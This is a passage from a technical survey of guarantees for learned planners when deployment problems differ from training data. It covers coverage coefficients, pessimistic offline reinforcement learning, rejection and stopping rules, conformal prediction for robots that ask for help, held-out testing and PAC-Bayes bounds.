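The ratio is less useful when a rare type of problem becomes common. Suppose deliveries that need a crane rise from 1 percent of problems to 30 percent, while the mix within each type stays the same. C is then 30, and Cε is 150 percent, which limits nothing. A better bound uses the *total variation distance* between P and Q, which is half the sum of |Q(x) − P(x)| over all problems. This is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of problems, so

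Q(B) ≤ ε + TV(P, Q).

The distance here is 29 percentage points, so at most 5 + 29 = 34 percent of new problems fail. The exact worst case is slightly lower. If the planner fails on every crane delivery, they account for one of the five percentage points of failure in training. The other four come from the remaining problems, whose share falls from 99 to 70 percent. The failure rate on new problems is then 30 + 4 × 70/99, or about 33 percent.

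There is about a 4 percent chance that 324 recorded runs include no crane deliveries. In that case, a safe planner may have to refuse every crane delivery.

To guarantee a failure rate of 5 percent on the new mix, the planner would need an ε of one in 600, or about 9,700 trajectories from the old mix. Only 324 trajectories from the new mix would be enough. Someone who knows what the new problems will look like can therefore reach the same guarantee with far fewer demonstrations by recording new ones than by enlarging the old collection.

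If crane deliveries never occurred in training, C is infinite, and no number of recordings can guarantee a limit on their failure rate. The overall failure rate is still limited if crane deliveries remain rare. For example, if they make up 10 percent of the new problems and at most 5 percent of the other problems fail, the overall rate is at most 10 + 0.9 × 5, or 14.5 percent, even if every crane delivery fails.

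When outcomes are random and the guarantee is p−ε, C has to multiply the planner's whole failure rate, not just ε. Suppose half of all trips are short and half are long, and the demonstrator succeeds on 60 percent of each. The planner succeeds on all short trips but only 20 percent of long ones. Its better results on short trips offset its worse results on long ones, so it matches the demonstrator's average and ε could be zero. If all later trips are long, long trips are twice as common as before, so C is 2. Cε is still zero, yet the planner now does 40 percentage points worse than the demonstrator. Multiplying the planner's original failure rate of 40 percent by C gives a bound of 80 percent, which equals its new failure rate.

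### Coverage of states and actions

The same ratio can compare the steps a policy takes with the steps in the recordings. This is how researchers measure data quality in *offline reinforcement learning*, which tries to find a policy with a high total payoff from a fixed set of recordings. Let d(s, a) be the share of a policy's steps in which it is in state s and takes action a, and let μ(s, a) be the corresponding share in the recordings. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define the policy's *coverage coefficient* as the smallest C for which

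d(s, a) ≤ C · μ(s, a) for every state s and action a.

If the recordings come from the policy itself, C is 1. Suppose instead that a demonstrator takes the main road in one run out of ten and the mountain pass in the other nine, and both routes have the same number of steps. A policy that always takes the main road then has a C of 10. If no recorded run used the main road, its C would be infinite.

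Comparing whole runs instead of steps gives much larger ratios. Jiang and Xie describe a world with one state and two actions, in which the demonstrator picks each action half the time. A policy that always picks the same action has a coverage coefficient of 2. But over H steps, its complete run is 2^H times as likely as under the demonstrator, or about a million times for 20 steps. Methods that reweight complete runs need enough data to make up for that factor, even though a modest number of recordings shows what both actions do. Methods that work with states can instead combine steps from different runs.

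Guarantees differ in which policies the recordings must cover. A learner that estimates the value of every policy and picks the one with the highest estimate needs a small C for all of them, because any poorly covered policy might look best by accident. Covering every policy this well may be impossible. In a tree-shaped world where each of 20 steps offers two new branches, there are about a million paths, and at least one has a C of a million or more no matter how the recordings are distributed.

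A more cautious learner needs the recordings to cover only one good policy well. Jiang and Xie show that it can compete with any policy the recordings cover, even when the best policy is not among them. In the tree, a demonstrator who always takes the best path gives that path a C of 1, and the recordings don't need to cover the other paths.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that if the best policy's C is infinite, meaning the demonstrations don't cover that policy, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the demonstrator's. This is true in the worst case, for instance when the demonstrator always does the same thing. But a demonstrator whose behavior varies may cover a policy that does better than their average, as with the main road and the pass, and a learner can then find that policy.

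Data that covers only one good policy can also be insufficient when a neural network has to generalize between states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions* (2023) describes a learned policy that earns nothing even though it picks an action with the highest possible value in every covered state. An action can have the highest value because an ideal policy would do well after it, but still lead to states outside the data, where the learned policy had no examples to learn from.

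Jiang and Xie also report a proof that accurate evaluation can be infeasible even if the recordings cover the policy and one of the candidate value functions is exactly right. Many positive results therefore add an assumption called *Bellman completeness*. The learner works backward from later steps to earlier ones, and the assumption requires the candidates to include the right answer to every intermediate problem, not just the final one. Adding candidates can break this assumption, so a bigger network doesn't necessarily help.

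### Why search finds the model's mistakes

A planner that searches an ordinary learned model tends to pick plans whose chances of success the model overestimates. Suppose a truck can reach C by a main road or by any of 20 side roads. It arrives on time on 90 percent of trips by the main road and on half of trips by each side road. The recordings contain 900 trips on the main road and five on each side road.

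A side road that is on time half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of being on time for all five trips. The chance that at least one side road has a perfect record is 47 percent with 20 side roads and 96 percent with 100. When one does, a planner that picks the road with the highest observed success rate takes a side road and arrives on time only half the time. Each road's estimate is right on average, but the planner picks the highest one, and a large overestimate is more likely when there are more roads to choose from.

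A learner can do badly even when the demonstrator usually chooses well. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any number of recordings from 500 upward, there is a problem in which the demonstrator picks the best option more than 90 percent of the time, yet a learner that picks the option with the highest average reward in the recordings loses almost 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, known as *pessimism*, is to pick the option with the highest lower limit. SAM+, the method for random outcomes, does the same for whole policies. Each lower limit is again the estimate minus √( ln(2/δ′) / (2n) ), where n is the number of recorded uses and δ′ = δ/k for k options.

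With 21 roads and δ = 5 percent, the margin is 0.06 for the main road and 0.82 for a side road. The planner takes the main road because its lower limit is about 0.84, compared with 0.18 for a side road with a perfect record.

The proof is short. Write r for an option's true success rate and r⁻ for its lower limit. If all the limits are valid, then

r(best) − r(chosen) ≤ r(best) − r⁻(chosen) ≤ r(best) − r⁻(best).

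The first inequality holds because r⁻(chosen) is no higher than r(chosen), and the second because the learner chose the option with the highest lower limit. The loss is therefore at most the uncertainty about the best option, which is about 0.12 here. Uncertainty about the other options does not affect this bound, which is why the recordings need to cover only one good policy.

If the demonstrator picks the best option in one out of C recordings, that option appears about m/C times in m recordings, and the margin of error on its estimated value is proportional to √(C/m). Keeping the loss to at most ε therefore requires on the order of C/ε² recordings. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this rate in general when C is at least 2.

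For problems with many steps, a pessimistic planner subtracts a margin for every state and action as it works backward from the goal. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, show that the number of recorded steps it needs is on the order of

|S| · C · H³ / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors, where |S| is the number of states, C is the best policy's coverage coefficient, H is the effective horizon and each step pays between 0 and 1. A matching lower bound shows that no learner can need substantially fewer in the worst case. If the learner could instead try any action in any state, the number of actions would replace C. With 50 actions and a C of 10, the demonstrations are worth more than the freedom to experiment, at least for finding one good policy.

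That can be too little data to learn the world's rules accurately. With 1,000 states and 50 actions, a full model contains 50 million probabilities. For a C of 10, a horizon of 10 and a tolerated loss of one tenth of the maximum payoff, the formula gives about 10 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The planner can do well with an inaccurate model because it relies only on the parts the recordings cover.

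The cautious action model is also pessimistic in a deterministic world, because it rules out every step on which the models that fit the recorded demonstrations differ.

Pessimism can be much less efficient than copying the most frequent choice if the demonstrator usually picks the best option. In a problem with a single decision and a demonstrator who is right 90 percent of the time, 20 recordings reduce the expected loss from copying to less than 0.004 percentage points, while the pessimistic learner's guarantee improves only with the square root of the number of recordings. But copying the most frequent choice can fail completely when the demonstrator is right less than half the time.

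With several situations, the pessimistic learner adapts to the demonstrator by itself. For problems with one decision in each of |S| situations, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that its loss is on the order of

√( |S|(C−1)/m ) + |S|/m.

For 36 situations and 10,000 recordings, this comes to about 0.4 percent when C is 1 and 6.4 percent when C is 2, again ignoring constants and logarithms. When C is 1, the first term is zero and the loss falls in proportion to 1/m, as in behavior cloning.

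A worst-case planner may do worse than the demonstrator, because a policy with a good worst case isn't necessarily good in the actual world. Jiang and Xie describe a variant that avoids this by maximizing the worst-case advantage over the demonstrator. Copying the demonstrator has an advantage of zero in every candidate world, so if copying is among the available policies, the planner's choice has a worst-case advantage of at least zero. The planner therefore never does worse than the demonstrator if the true world is among the candidates.

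Pessimism is harder to apply with neural networks because they rarely come with reliable error margins for individual states. A common substitute is to penalize actions the demonstrator would be unlikely to choose. Jiang and Xie point out that this penalty controls only the ratio for whole runs, which can grow exponentially with the horizon.

### Other rules

When the rules change, the loss depends on how often a policy encounters the change. Suppose that, for every state and action, the probabilities of the next state change by at most η in total variation distance. We can then match the random events in the two worlds so that each step has the same outcome in both with probability at least 1−η. A run of L steps is identical in both worlds with probability at least (1−η)^L, which is at least 1−Lη. For any policy, therefore,

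|success rate in the new world − success rate in the old world| ≤ Lη.

A change of 1 percent per step can lower the success rate of a four-step delivery by up to four percentage points. The possible loss adds up over the steps as it does in the horizon effect in copying, but here it comes from changed outcomes rather than wrong actions.

Usually only some actions change, and only the steps that use them add to the loss. If loading becomes two percentage points less reliable and everything else stays the same, the success rate of a delivery with one loading step falls by at most two points, not eight. For a closed road, η is 1, but the loss is at most the share of runs that would have used that road. If 3 percent of a planner's plans cross a bridge that is now closed, at most 3 percent of its plans fail because of the closure.

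The policy that was best in the old world may no longer be best in the new one. Its success rate can fall by at most Lη and another policy's can rise by at most Lη, so it ends up at most 2Lη behind the new best policy.

The argument also works for a learned model that differs from a world whose rules stay the same. Jiang and Xie use a similar calculation to turn errors in a model's predictions into errors in its estimates of how well a policy does. The difficulty is that the learner can measure these errors only on recorded steps. If the average error there is e, it can be C times as large on the steps that the planned policy takes, where C is that policy's coverage coefficient. The model's estimate of the success rate can therefore be wrong by up to

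L · C · e.

With 20 steps, a C of 10 and an average error of 0.1 percent, the loss can be at most 20 percentage points. If the learner reaches states that the demonstrator never does, C is infinite, and accuracy on the recordings doesn't limit the loss. The networks trained on shortest routes through Manhattan were in this position after a forced detour.

A planner can also prepare for changed rules in advance. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) analyzes learners that maximize the worst-case payoff over all worlds within a chosen distance of the recorded one. How much data they need depends on a separate coverage coefficient, because a changed world can push even a good policy into states it would otherwise rarely visit. Someone still has to choose how large a change to allow for, since recordings of the old world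 can't determine it.

### Trained on small problems, tested on large ones

Researchers have tested increases in the number of objects especially thoroughly. If all training problems have at most 30 blocks, a problem with 31 blocks has zero probability in training, and C is infinite. None of the ratio bounds applies, so any success must come from structure that small and large problems share.

General descriptions provide this structure for action models. Juba and colleagues note that if a model treats every concrete action separately and was learned with eight blocks, it cannot solve problems with nine because it has no actions for the ninth. A general description of stacking applies to any number of blocks and remains safe if the new blocks obey the same rules. But the planner still has to find a plan, and large problems can have too many possible plans to search without guidance.

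The learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition tested whether planners can learn such guidance from small problems. The planners received the correct action model and had to learn only which actions to prefer. *Graph Learning for Planning* (2024) describes the benchmark as ten domains with 90 test problems each, many with about ten times as many objects as the training problems. In the paper's experiments, planners had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem.

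Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, used this benchmark to test GSP, a neural network that scores the possible actions in each state. GSP learns from its own searches on the training problems, not from a demonstrator. At test time it can either take the highest-scoring action at every step or use the scores to guide a search. The table also includes WL features, a 2025 method that learns from solutions found by optimal planners, and LAMA, a conventional planner that needs no training:

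| Domain | Largest problem, training / test | GSP without search | GSP with search | WL features | LAMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 29 / 488 objects | 100% | 79% | 73% | 61% |
| Miconic | 21 / 681 objects | 100% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Spanner | 28 / 833 objects | 100% | 27% | 71% | 33% |
| Ferry | 25 / 1,461 objects | 87% | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Transport | 34 / 453 objects | 73% | 57% | 56% | 77% |
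| Satellite | 27 / 596 objects | 61% | 33% | 57% | 100% |
| Childsnack | 51 / 1,326 objects | 41% | 29% | 52% | 40% |
| Rovers | 28 / 596 objects | 24% | 11% | 50% | 79% |
| Floortile | 9×3 / 34×28 grid | 20% | 28% | 3% | 13% |
| Sokoban | 11×11 / 99×99 grid | 14% | 32% | 37% | 44% |

In Blocksworld, GSP solved every test problem without search, including one with 17 times as many blocks as any problem it was trained on. It solved an average of 62 percent of the problems across the ten domains, about the same as LAMA. Other learned planners did better in some domains. Distincter, a 2025 system that skips symmetric alternatives, solved 71 percent in Childsnack, and Lifted HER, another recent system, solved 96 percent in Transport.

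These numbers don't isolate the effect of the change in size, because larger problems are also harder. LAMA, which wasn't trained on small problems, still failed on more than a third of the test problems. In the hardest Childsnack problem, more than 46 million actions are possible in the first state.

GSP can use its network's scores to choose actions directly or to guide a search. On training problems, the scores eventually guided the search so well that it examined hardly any states outside the final plan. On larger problems, the network could often still rank the actions available in one state, which is all that acting without search requires. A search also has to compare actions from different states, and Aichmüller and colleagues found that the scores became unreliable for this much sooner. That unreliability and the huge number of possible actions explain why search made the results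 worse in eight of the ten domains. The exceptions were Floortile and Sokoban, puzzles in which choosing the best-looking action at every step usually fails.

More training problems would probably not raise the low scores in Rovers and Satellite. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute these scores to a known limit of this kind of network, which cannot distinguish some situations that require different actions.

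Sokoban also allows a rough comparison with problems of unchanged size. On 1,000 new puzzles with the same 10×10 grid and four boxes as in training, GSP solved 68 percent without search and all of them with search. In the competition's version, which has slightly different rules and grids of up to 99×99, it solved 14 percent without search and 32 percent with search.

In PushWorld, a related puzzle, the shapes of the objects change as well. After training on randomly generated Level 0 puzzles, GSP without search solved 93 of 200 new ones at that level, but only 5 of 63 hand-designed Level 1 puzzles, which have larger and more varied shapes. With search, it solved all 200 at Level 0 and 48 of the 63 at Level 1. Search made up for much of the change between levels because the planner had the true rules and could use them to check the network's suggestions before acting. Aichmüller and colleagues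 had to leave out five more Level 1 puzzles because the network could not process a kind of fact that they involve and that never occurs at Level 0.

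## Refusing, stopping and testing when the problems may have changed

When deployment includes situations that no demonstration covered, the ratio bounds of the previous section become infinite, and a learner that must act in every situation has no guarantee. A learner that may decline to act can still have one, because it only needs to be right where it acts. Another option is to collect some data from deployment and test the finished planner on it.

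### Declining single cases

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, worked this out for single yes-or-no decisions. Their learner gets training cases with the right answers, drawn from a distribution P, and new cases without answers, drawn from a distribution Q that can be completely different. It may reject a case instead of answering. The goal is that, with probability at least 1−δ,

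(share of P that it rejects) + (share of Q that it answers wrongly) ≤ ε.

The formula doesn't limit how much of Q the learner rejects. If all the new cases are unfamiliar, the learner may have to reject all of them.

Suppose an algorithm called Rejectron must predict whether a bridge will hold a truck. In training, every truck under 5 tons crossed safely and every truck over 20 tons was too heavy, and Rejectron sets the limit at 12 tons. Many of the new trucks weigh 15 tons. A rule with the limit at 18 tons fits the training data just as well but gives a different answer for these trucks, so Rejectron makes no prediction for any truck between 12 and 18 tons. It keeps searching for such rules until no rule that fits the training data disagrees with its own on more than a fraction ε of the remaining new cases.

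The correct rule also fits the training data. If the learner's rule were wrong on more than a share ε of the remaining new cases, the correct rule would disagree with it there, and the search would have continued. Rejectron never rejects a training case, so it rarely rejects other cases from P. The guarantee assumes that the right answer for a given case stays the same, so it would fail if, for example, a bridge weakened between training and use.

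Tolerating any Q takes more data, because the number of training cases needed grows with 1/ε² instead of the usual 1/ε. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this in general. In a small experiment, they trained a classifier on lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case letters and capitals. A version of the algorithm rejected mostly capitals and was highly accurate on the letters it accepted.

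### Stopping partway through a run

Surbhi Goel, Jonathan Pei and James Wang extend this idea to whole runs in *Learning When to Stop*. Their learner has demonstrations from a training world that show both states and actions, and recordings of the same demonstrator in the test world that show only states. For example, a company might have full driving data from its own cars in one city but only dashcam footage from another. The rules of the two worlds can differ in any way.

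The learner produces a policy together with a rule for when to stop, which must meet two requirements:

- **Completeness.** In the training world, the policy stops in at most a share ε of runs.
- **Soundness.** In the test world, the policy's expected cost before it stops is at most ε higher than the demonstrator's would be under the same stopping rule.

The SeqRejectron algorithm keeps every candidate policy that matches all the recorded actions. It picks one to act and a small set of others to compare it with, and stops as soon as any of them would take a different action. Suppose all the demonstrations come from dry roads. One candidate always brakes 20 meters before a turn, while another brakes earlier in snow. They agree on every dry road, but on a snowy road the car stops before the first turn, because the demonstrations don't show which candidate is right.

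The policy stops too late if the demonstrator's own policy would depart from it before any rival does. Using every candidate as a rival would prevent this, but the policy might then stop all the time, even in the training world.

A few rivals are enough. If the demonstrator's policy and the learner's 19 rivals are all random draws from the same candidates, then in any run each of these 20 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the acting policy. The chance that the demonstrator's policy disagrees before any rival does is therefore at most 1 in 20.

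The real demonstrator's policy is fixed, but the learner has a good response to every way of drawing it at random. By the minimax theorem of game theory, there is therefore a single random way of choosing rivals that works, on average, for every possible demonstrator. Keeping late stops below a share ρ takes about 1/ρ rivals, regardless of the length of the runs or the number of candidates. The learner can find these rivals with the state-only recordings, because choosing them depends only on where the candidates would disagree.

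If costs are scaled so that a run costs at most 1, the number of runs needed from each world is on the order of

ln|Π| / ε²,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Applying Rejectron separately at each of H steps would require on the order of

H² · ln|Π| / ε²

runs, because errors add up over the steps and each step could only use a share ε/H of the tolerance. For runs of 100 steps, that is 10,000 times as many. As with behavior cloning, the horizon disappears only if the same policy applies at every step.

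The theorem's constants are large. With the 12³⁶ candidate policies of the truck example and ε = δ = 5 percent, about 2.5 million demonstrations, 12 million state-only runs and 700 rivals satisfy the theorem. One set of 100 rivals works only on average, so the algorithm combines seven sets to reach the required confidence. Behavior cloning needed about 1,850 demonstrations when nothing changed.

### Demonstrators who act at random

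If the demonstrator sometimes chooses at random, a single disagreement means little. Goel and colleagues therefore add up the squared Hellinger distance between the action probabilities of two policies,

1 − Σ √(p(a) · q(a)),

over the steps of a run, and stop when the total for any rival exceeds a threshold θ. If one policy turns left half the time and another 60 percent of the time, the distance is only 0.005 per step. After 200 such steps, it adds up to about 1.

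Random demonstrators also raise the number of demonstrations needed. *Learning When to Stop* proves that any learner whose acting policy is one of the candidates can need at least on the order of ln|Π|/ε³ demonstrations, even when there is only one decision. The randomness adds a factor of 1/ε, which is 20 at ε = 5 percent. The algorithm's own guarantee can require as many as 1/ε⁵, and nobody has closed the gap between the two bounds.

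The experiments used much less data. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the training world had no wind and the test world had a steady wind from one side. The researchers used 30 demonstrations, 30 state-only runs and three rivals, which they chose with a simpler method than the proof uses. At a suitable threshold, the policy almost never handed over control in the training world but often did in the wind. This test covered one task and one kind of change, and the results depended heavily on the threshold, so it mainly shows that the idea can work at a small scale.

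### Stopping is not arriving

A policy that always stops immediately in the test world is perfectly sound, because it incurs no cost before stopping. Completeness doesn't rule out such a policy, because it only concerns the training world. The two requirements therefore don't guarantee that a policy will reach any goal after the change.

Such a guarantee requires a limit on how much the test world differs from the training world. Goel and colleagues show that the stopping rate in the test world is at most the sum of three numbers: the bound on how often the rule would stop the demonstrator in the training world, the total variation distance between the demonstrator's state sequences in the two worlds, and the share of late stops. If these are 2.5, 20 and 5 percent, the policy stops in at most 27.5 percent of runs. In all the other runs covered by this calculation, it does exactly what the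 demonstrator would do, so its success rate is also at most 27.5 percentage points below the demonstrator's. But if the two worlds never produce the same state sequence, the distance is 100 percent, and the policy may stop every time.

Stopping can also do harm, because this policy may leave a package halfway to its destination, whereas a safe planner refuses before it takes the first action. For the medical robots that can't replan inside a patient, stopping partway could be as bad as a failed plan.

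The paper also analyzes a version in which the demonstrator takes over after the stop. The analysis compares performance over the whole run, including the part after the handover, with how the demonstrator would have performed alone. This limits how often the policy can get into situations that the demonstrator can't rescue, but the demonstrator must be available during use.

### Asking a person to choose

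A planner can also ask for help before it acts. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses *conformal prediction*, which turns a program's confidence into sets of options that contain the right one with a chosen probability. A language model proposes four possible next steps for a robot, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a confidence to each of the five.

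To calibrate the system, someone labels the right option in 400 example situations. The system sorts the model's confidences in these right options from highest to lowest. For a target of 85 percent, it takes the 341st value, because 85 percent of 401 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If this value is 0.2, the system keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2 in a new situation. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

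If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its right option is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The probability that it is among the top 341 is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85 percent. This requires only that the 401 situations are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, which is always true of independent draws from one distribution. (In practice, Ren and colleagues set a slightly stricter threshold, so that the target holds for 99 percent of calibration samples and not just on average.)

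The system can meet its target even with a weak language model, but a worse model leads to larger sets and more questions. With GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias toward certain answer letters, the system still met its target but needed help in 86 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent with PaLM 2.

The guarantee applies to tasks completed with a person's help, and it assumes that the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85 percent, the robot had the right plan in 87 percent of trials but completed only 76 percent of the tasks. Without help, it completed 51 percent.

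### When the cases are no longer exchangeable

Calibrating each step separately doesn't work for longer tasks, because the steps of a run aren't independent draws and misses add up.

Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences. They score each sequence by the model's lowest confidence in the right option at any step, and the resulting threshold covers all the steps at once. The calibration sequences contain only situations that follow right choices, which is enough because a run with any miss already counts as a failure, as in the run-by-run bound for behavior cloning. In a food-sorting task with a target success rate of 75 percent, a real robot succeeded in 74 percent of 50 trials and asked for help at least once in 92 percent of trials.

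If the distribution of problems in deployment differs from the one used for calibration, coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the two, as *C-GRPO* (2026) shows for language models. However, some changes do not reduce coverage. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes warnings that a robot is close to a state where its policy fails. The warnings' coverage depends only on where the failures happen, so the warnings remain valid if a drone starts farther from the obstacles.

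*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a failure alarm for two-armed robots, calibrated on successful runs. It notes that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in deployment, because successive measurements are correlated, hardware wears, and operators and sensors change. Even when the guarantee holds, it limits false alarms but not missed failures.

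A planner can also cause the change itself. A self-driving car may keep a safety distance based on how far pedestrians strayed from their predicted paths. If the car then drives faster because the distance turned out to be generous, pedestrians will react differently, and the old recordings no longer apply. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a margin for this:

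new safety distance = calibrated distance + β · (size of the policy change),

where β limits how strongly a change in the car's controls can affect the pedestrian's path. If 95 percent of pedestrians stayed within 1.2 meters, β is 2 and the controls change by at most 0.1, the new distance is 1.4 meters. The car then collects new data and repeats the calculation. Each update keeps the guarantee, but only if β is correct, and β depends on how people react.

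*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also alternates between calibrating and producing new policies, and gives conditions under which the process converges. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds the same kind of margin for feedback controllers, and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does so for groups of agents.

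No such bound on reactions is necessary if the world stays the same and only the policy changes. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a policy known to be safe and a new one that may perform better. They know how likely each policy is to take any given action, so they can reweight the safe policy's recordings to estimate how often the new one would break a rule. A cap on the ratio of these probabilities limits how far the new policy may depart from the safe one. The method starts with a low cap and raises it as long as the estimated risk, with a margin for error, stays within the user's limit. It can't account for a road that has closed since the recordings were made, because the policies' probabilities contain no information about the closure.

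### Testing the finished planner

The most direct method is to draw new problems from deployment and let the planner try them. If its failure rate were above ε, the probability of n successes in a row would be below (1−ε)ⁿ. For ε = 5 percent and n = 59, this is 4.8 percent. So 59 problems without a failure show, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is at most 5 percent. Stricter limits take more tests, and so does every failure:

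| Failure rate to show | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most 5% | 59 problems | 93 | 124 |
| At most 1% | 299 problems | 473 | 628 |

The test requires no assumptions about the demonstrator, the learning method or the rules of the world. It also needs far fewer examples than the learning bounds, which were 324 demonstrations for the truck and about 5.6 × 10¹⁵ with random outcomes. However, it only checks an existing planner.

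The test problems must be drawn independently from those the planner will face in deployment, and the planner must be finished before the test. Someone who tests ten planners and keeps one that passes is more likely to pick one that passed by luck. To allow for this, each of the ten has to solve 104 problems without a failure instead of 59.

Ordinary tests require the planner to act, and some of its failures may be expensive. A safe action model in a deterministic world avoids this. Every plan it returns will work, so the share of unsolved problems is simply the share for which the planner returns no plan. Anyone with a list of start states and goals can measure this on a computer. If next week's 1,000 deliveries are already known and the planner finds plans for 930 of them, then those 930 plans will work and someone else has to handle the other 70. No statistics are needed. (Some of the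 70 may have no solution at all.)

If the rules have changed, some of the returned plans may fail, and only an attempt or an inspection will reveal which ones.

When outcomes are random, running the planner without carrying out its plans gives less information. If the world's probabilities haven't changed, the average of SAM+'s guaranteed success rates over the new problems is a valid lower limit on the true success rate, but measuring the true rate takes real attempts.

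### Guarantees for robots in new environments

Held-out problems can't be used for training, which is a disadvantage when data are scarce. *PAC-Bayes* bounds let a learner train on a set of environments and still calculate a guarantee from the same set. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applied these bounds to robots, where an environment can be a room full of obstacles or an object to pick up. The guarantee requires the training and future environments to come from the same distribution.

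The method works with a probability distribution over policies, from which the robot draws one each time. The user fixes a starting distribution P₀ before seeing the training environments, and training changes it to P. With probability at least 1−δ over N training environments,

failure rate in new environments ≤ failure rate in training + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved the distribution. If the divergence is 10, N is 1,000 and δ is 1 percent, the margin is 9.7 percentage points. A policy that fits the training environments closely but ends up far from P₀ gets a weaker guarantee.

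Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, used demonstrations to choose P₀. For a task in which a robot arm picks up mugs, they recorded 300 grasps in about an hour and trained a network to imitate them. The imitation alone succeeded in 83.3 percent of new simulated environments. They then improved it in 500 other environments, where the robot practiced in simulation without further demonstrations. The table shows results from both studies:

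| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Success in simulation | Success of the real robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone avoiding obstacles | 1,000 | 88.6% | – | 18 of 20 |
| Grasping various objects | 2,000 | 70.6% | – | – |
| Picking up mugs | 500 | 93.0% | 98.4% | 25, 25 and 24 of 25 |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 1,000 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 12, 13 and 14 of 15 |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 1,000 | 79.1% | 86.4% | 12, 12 and 12 of 15 |
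| Crossing a furnished room | 1,000 | 74.1% | 79.9% | – |

The environments in which the robot practices must match those in deployment, but the demonstrations don't have to come from the same distribution. Poor demonstrations give a worse starting point, so training has to move further from P₀ and the guarantee is weaker but still valid.

In two of the three series with easy boxes, the real robot did worse than the guaranteed 88.8 percent. Ren, Veer and Majumdar suspect imperfect depth images and small differences between the simulation and the real arm, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Chance could also explain the shortfall, since a robot that succeeds 88.8 percent of the time will succeed with 12 or fewer of 15 boxes in almost a quarter of such series.

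An ordinary test can give a stronger result than the PAC-Bayes bound if enough extra environments are available. The mug policy succeeded in 98.4 percent of 500 additional held-out simulated environments. At 99 percent confidence, this implies a success rate of at least about 96.5 percent, compared with 93.0 percent from the PAC-Bayes bound.

Majumdar and colleagues also derive a bound for environments that come from a different distribution than the training environments. The user has to supply a limit on how much the two distributions differ, and this limit can't be determined from the training environments.

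### What each method needs from deployment

The methods differ most in what someone has to collect after the change, or in anticipation of it:

| Method | Data from deployment | What it guarantees or measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running a safe planner without acting | Start states and goals | Share of problems without a plan |
| SeqRejectron | The demonstrator's runs, states only | Loss before stopping |
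| Conformal prediction with a person | Situations with the right options marked, and a person during use | Share of tasks completed with help |
| Conformal policy control | Runs of a safe policy, with rule violations marked | Risk of the new policy |
| PAC-Bayes bounds | Environments in which the policy can practice | Failure rate of the trained policy |
| Held-out tests | Attempts by the finished planner | Its failure rate |

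Start states and goals are usually the easiest data to get, since a delivery company has them as soon as customers place orders. State-only recordings require a demonstrator who already works in the new world, although nobody has to record the actions. Ren and colleagues took about four hours to mark the right options for 400 multi-step examples. The planner's own attempts can be easy to collect in a simulator, but the results then apply to the simulator, as may have been the case with the box-pushing robot.

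These data can also go out of date. One way to detect this is to keep ranking new cases against the old ones, a method that *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* recommends for checking each new observation. If nothing has changed, a new case is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If one case after another lands near the same end, the calibration no longer fits and needs new data.
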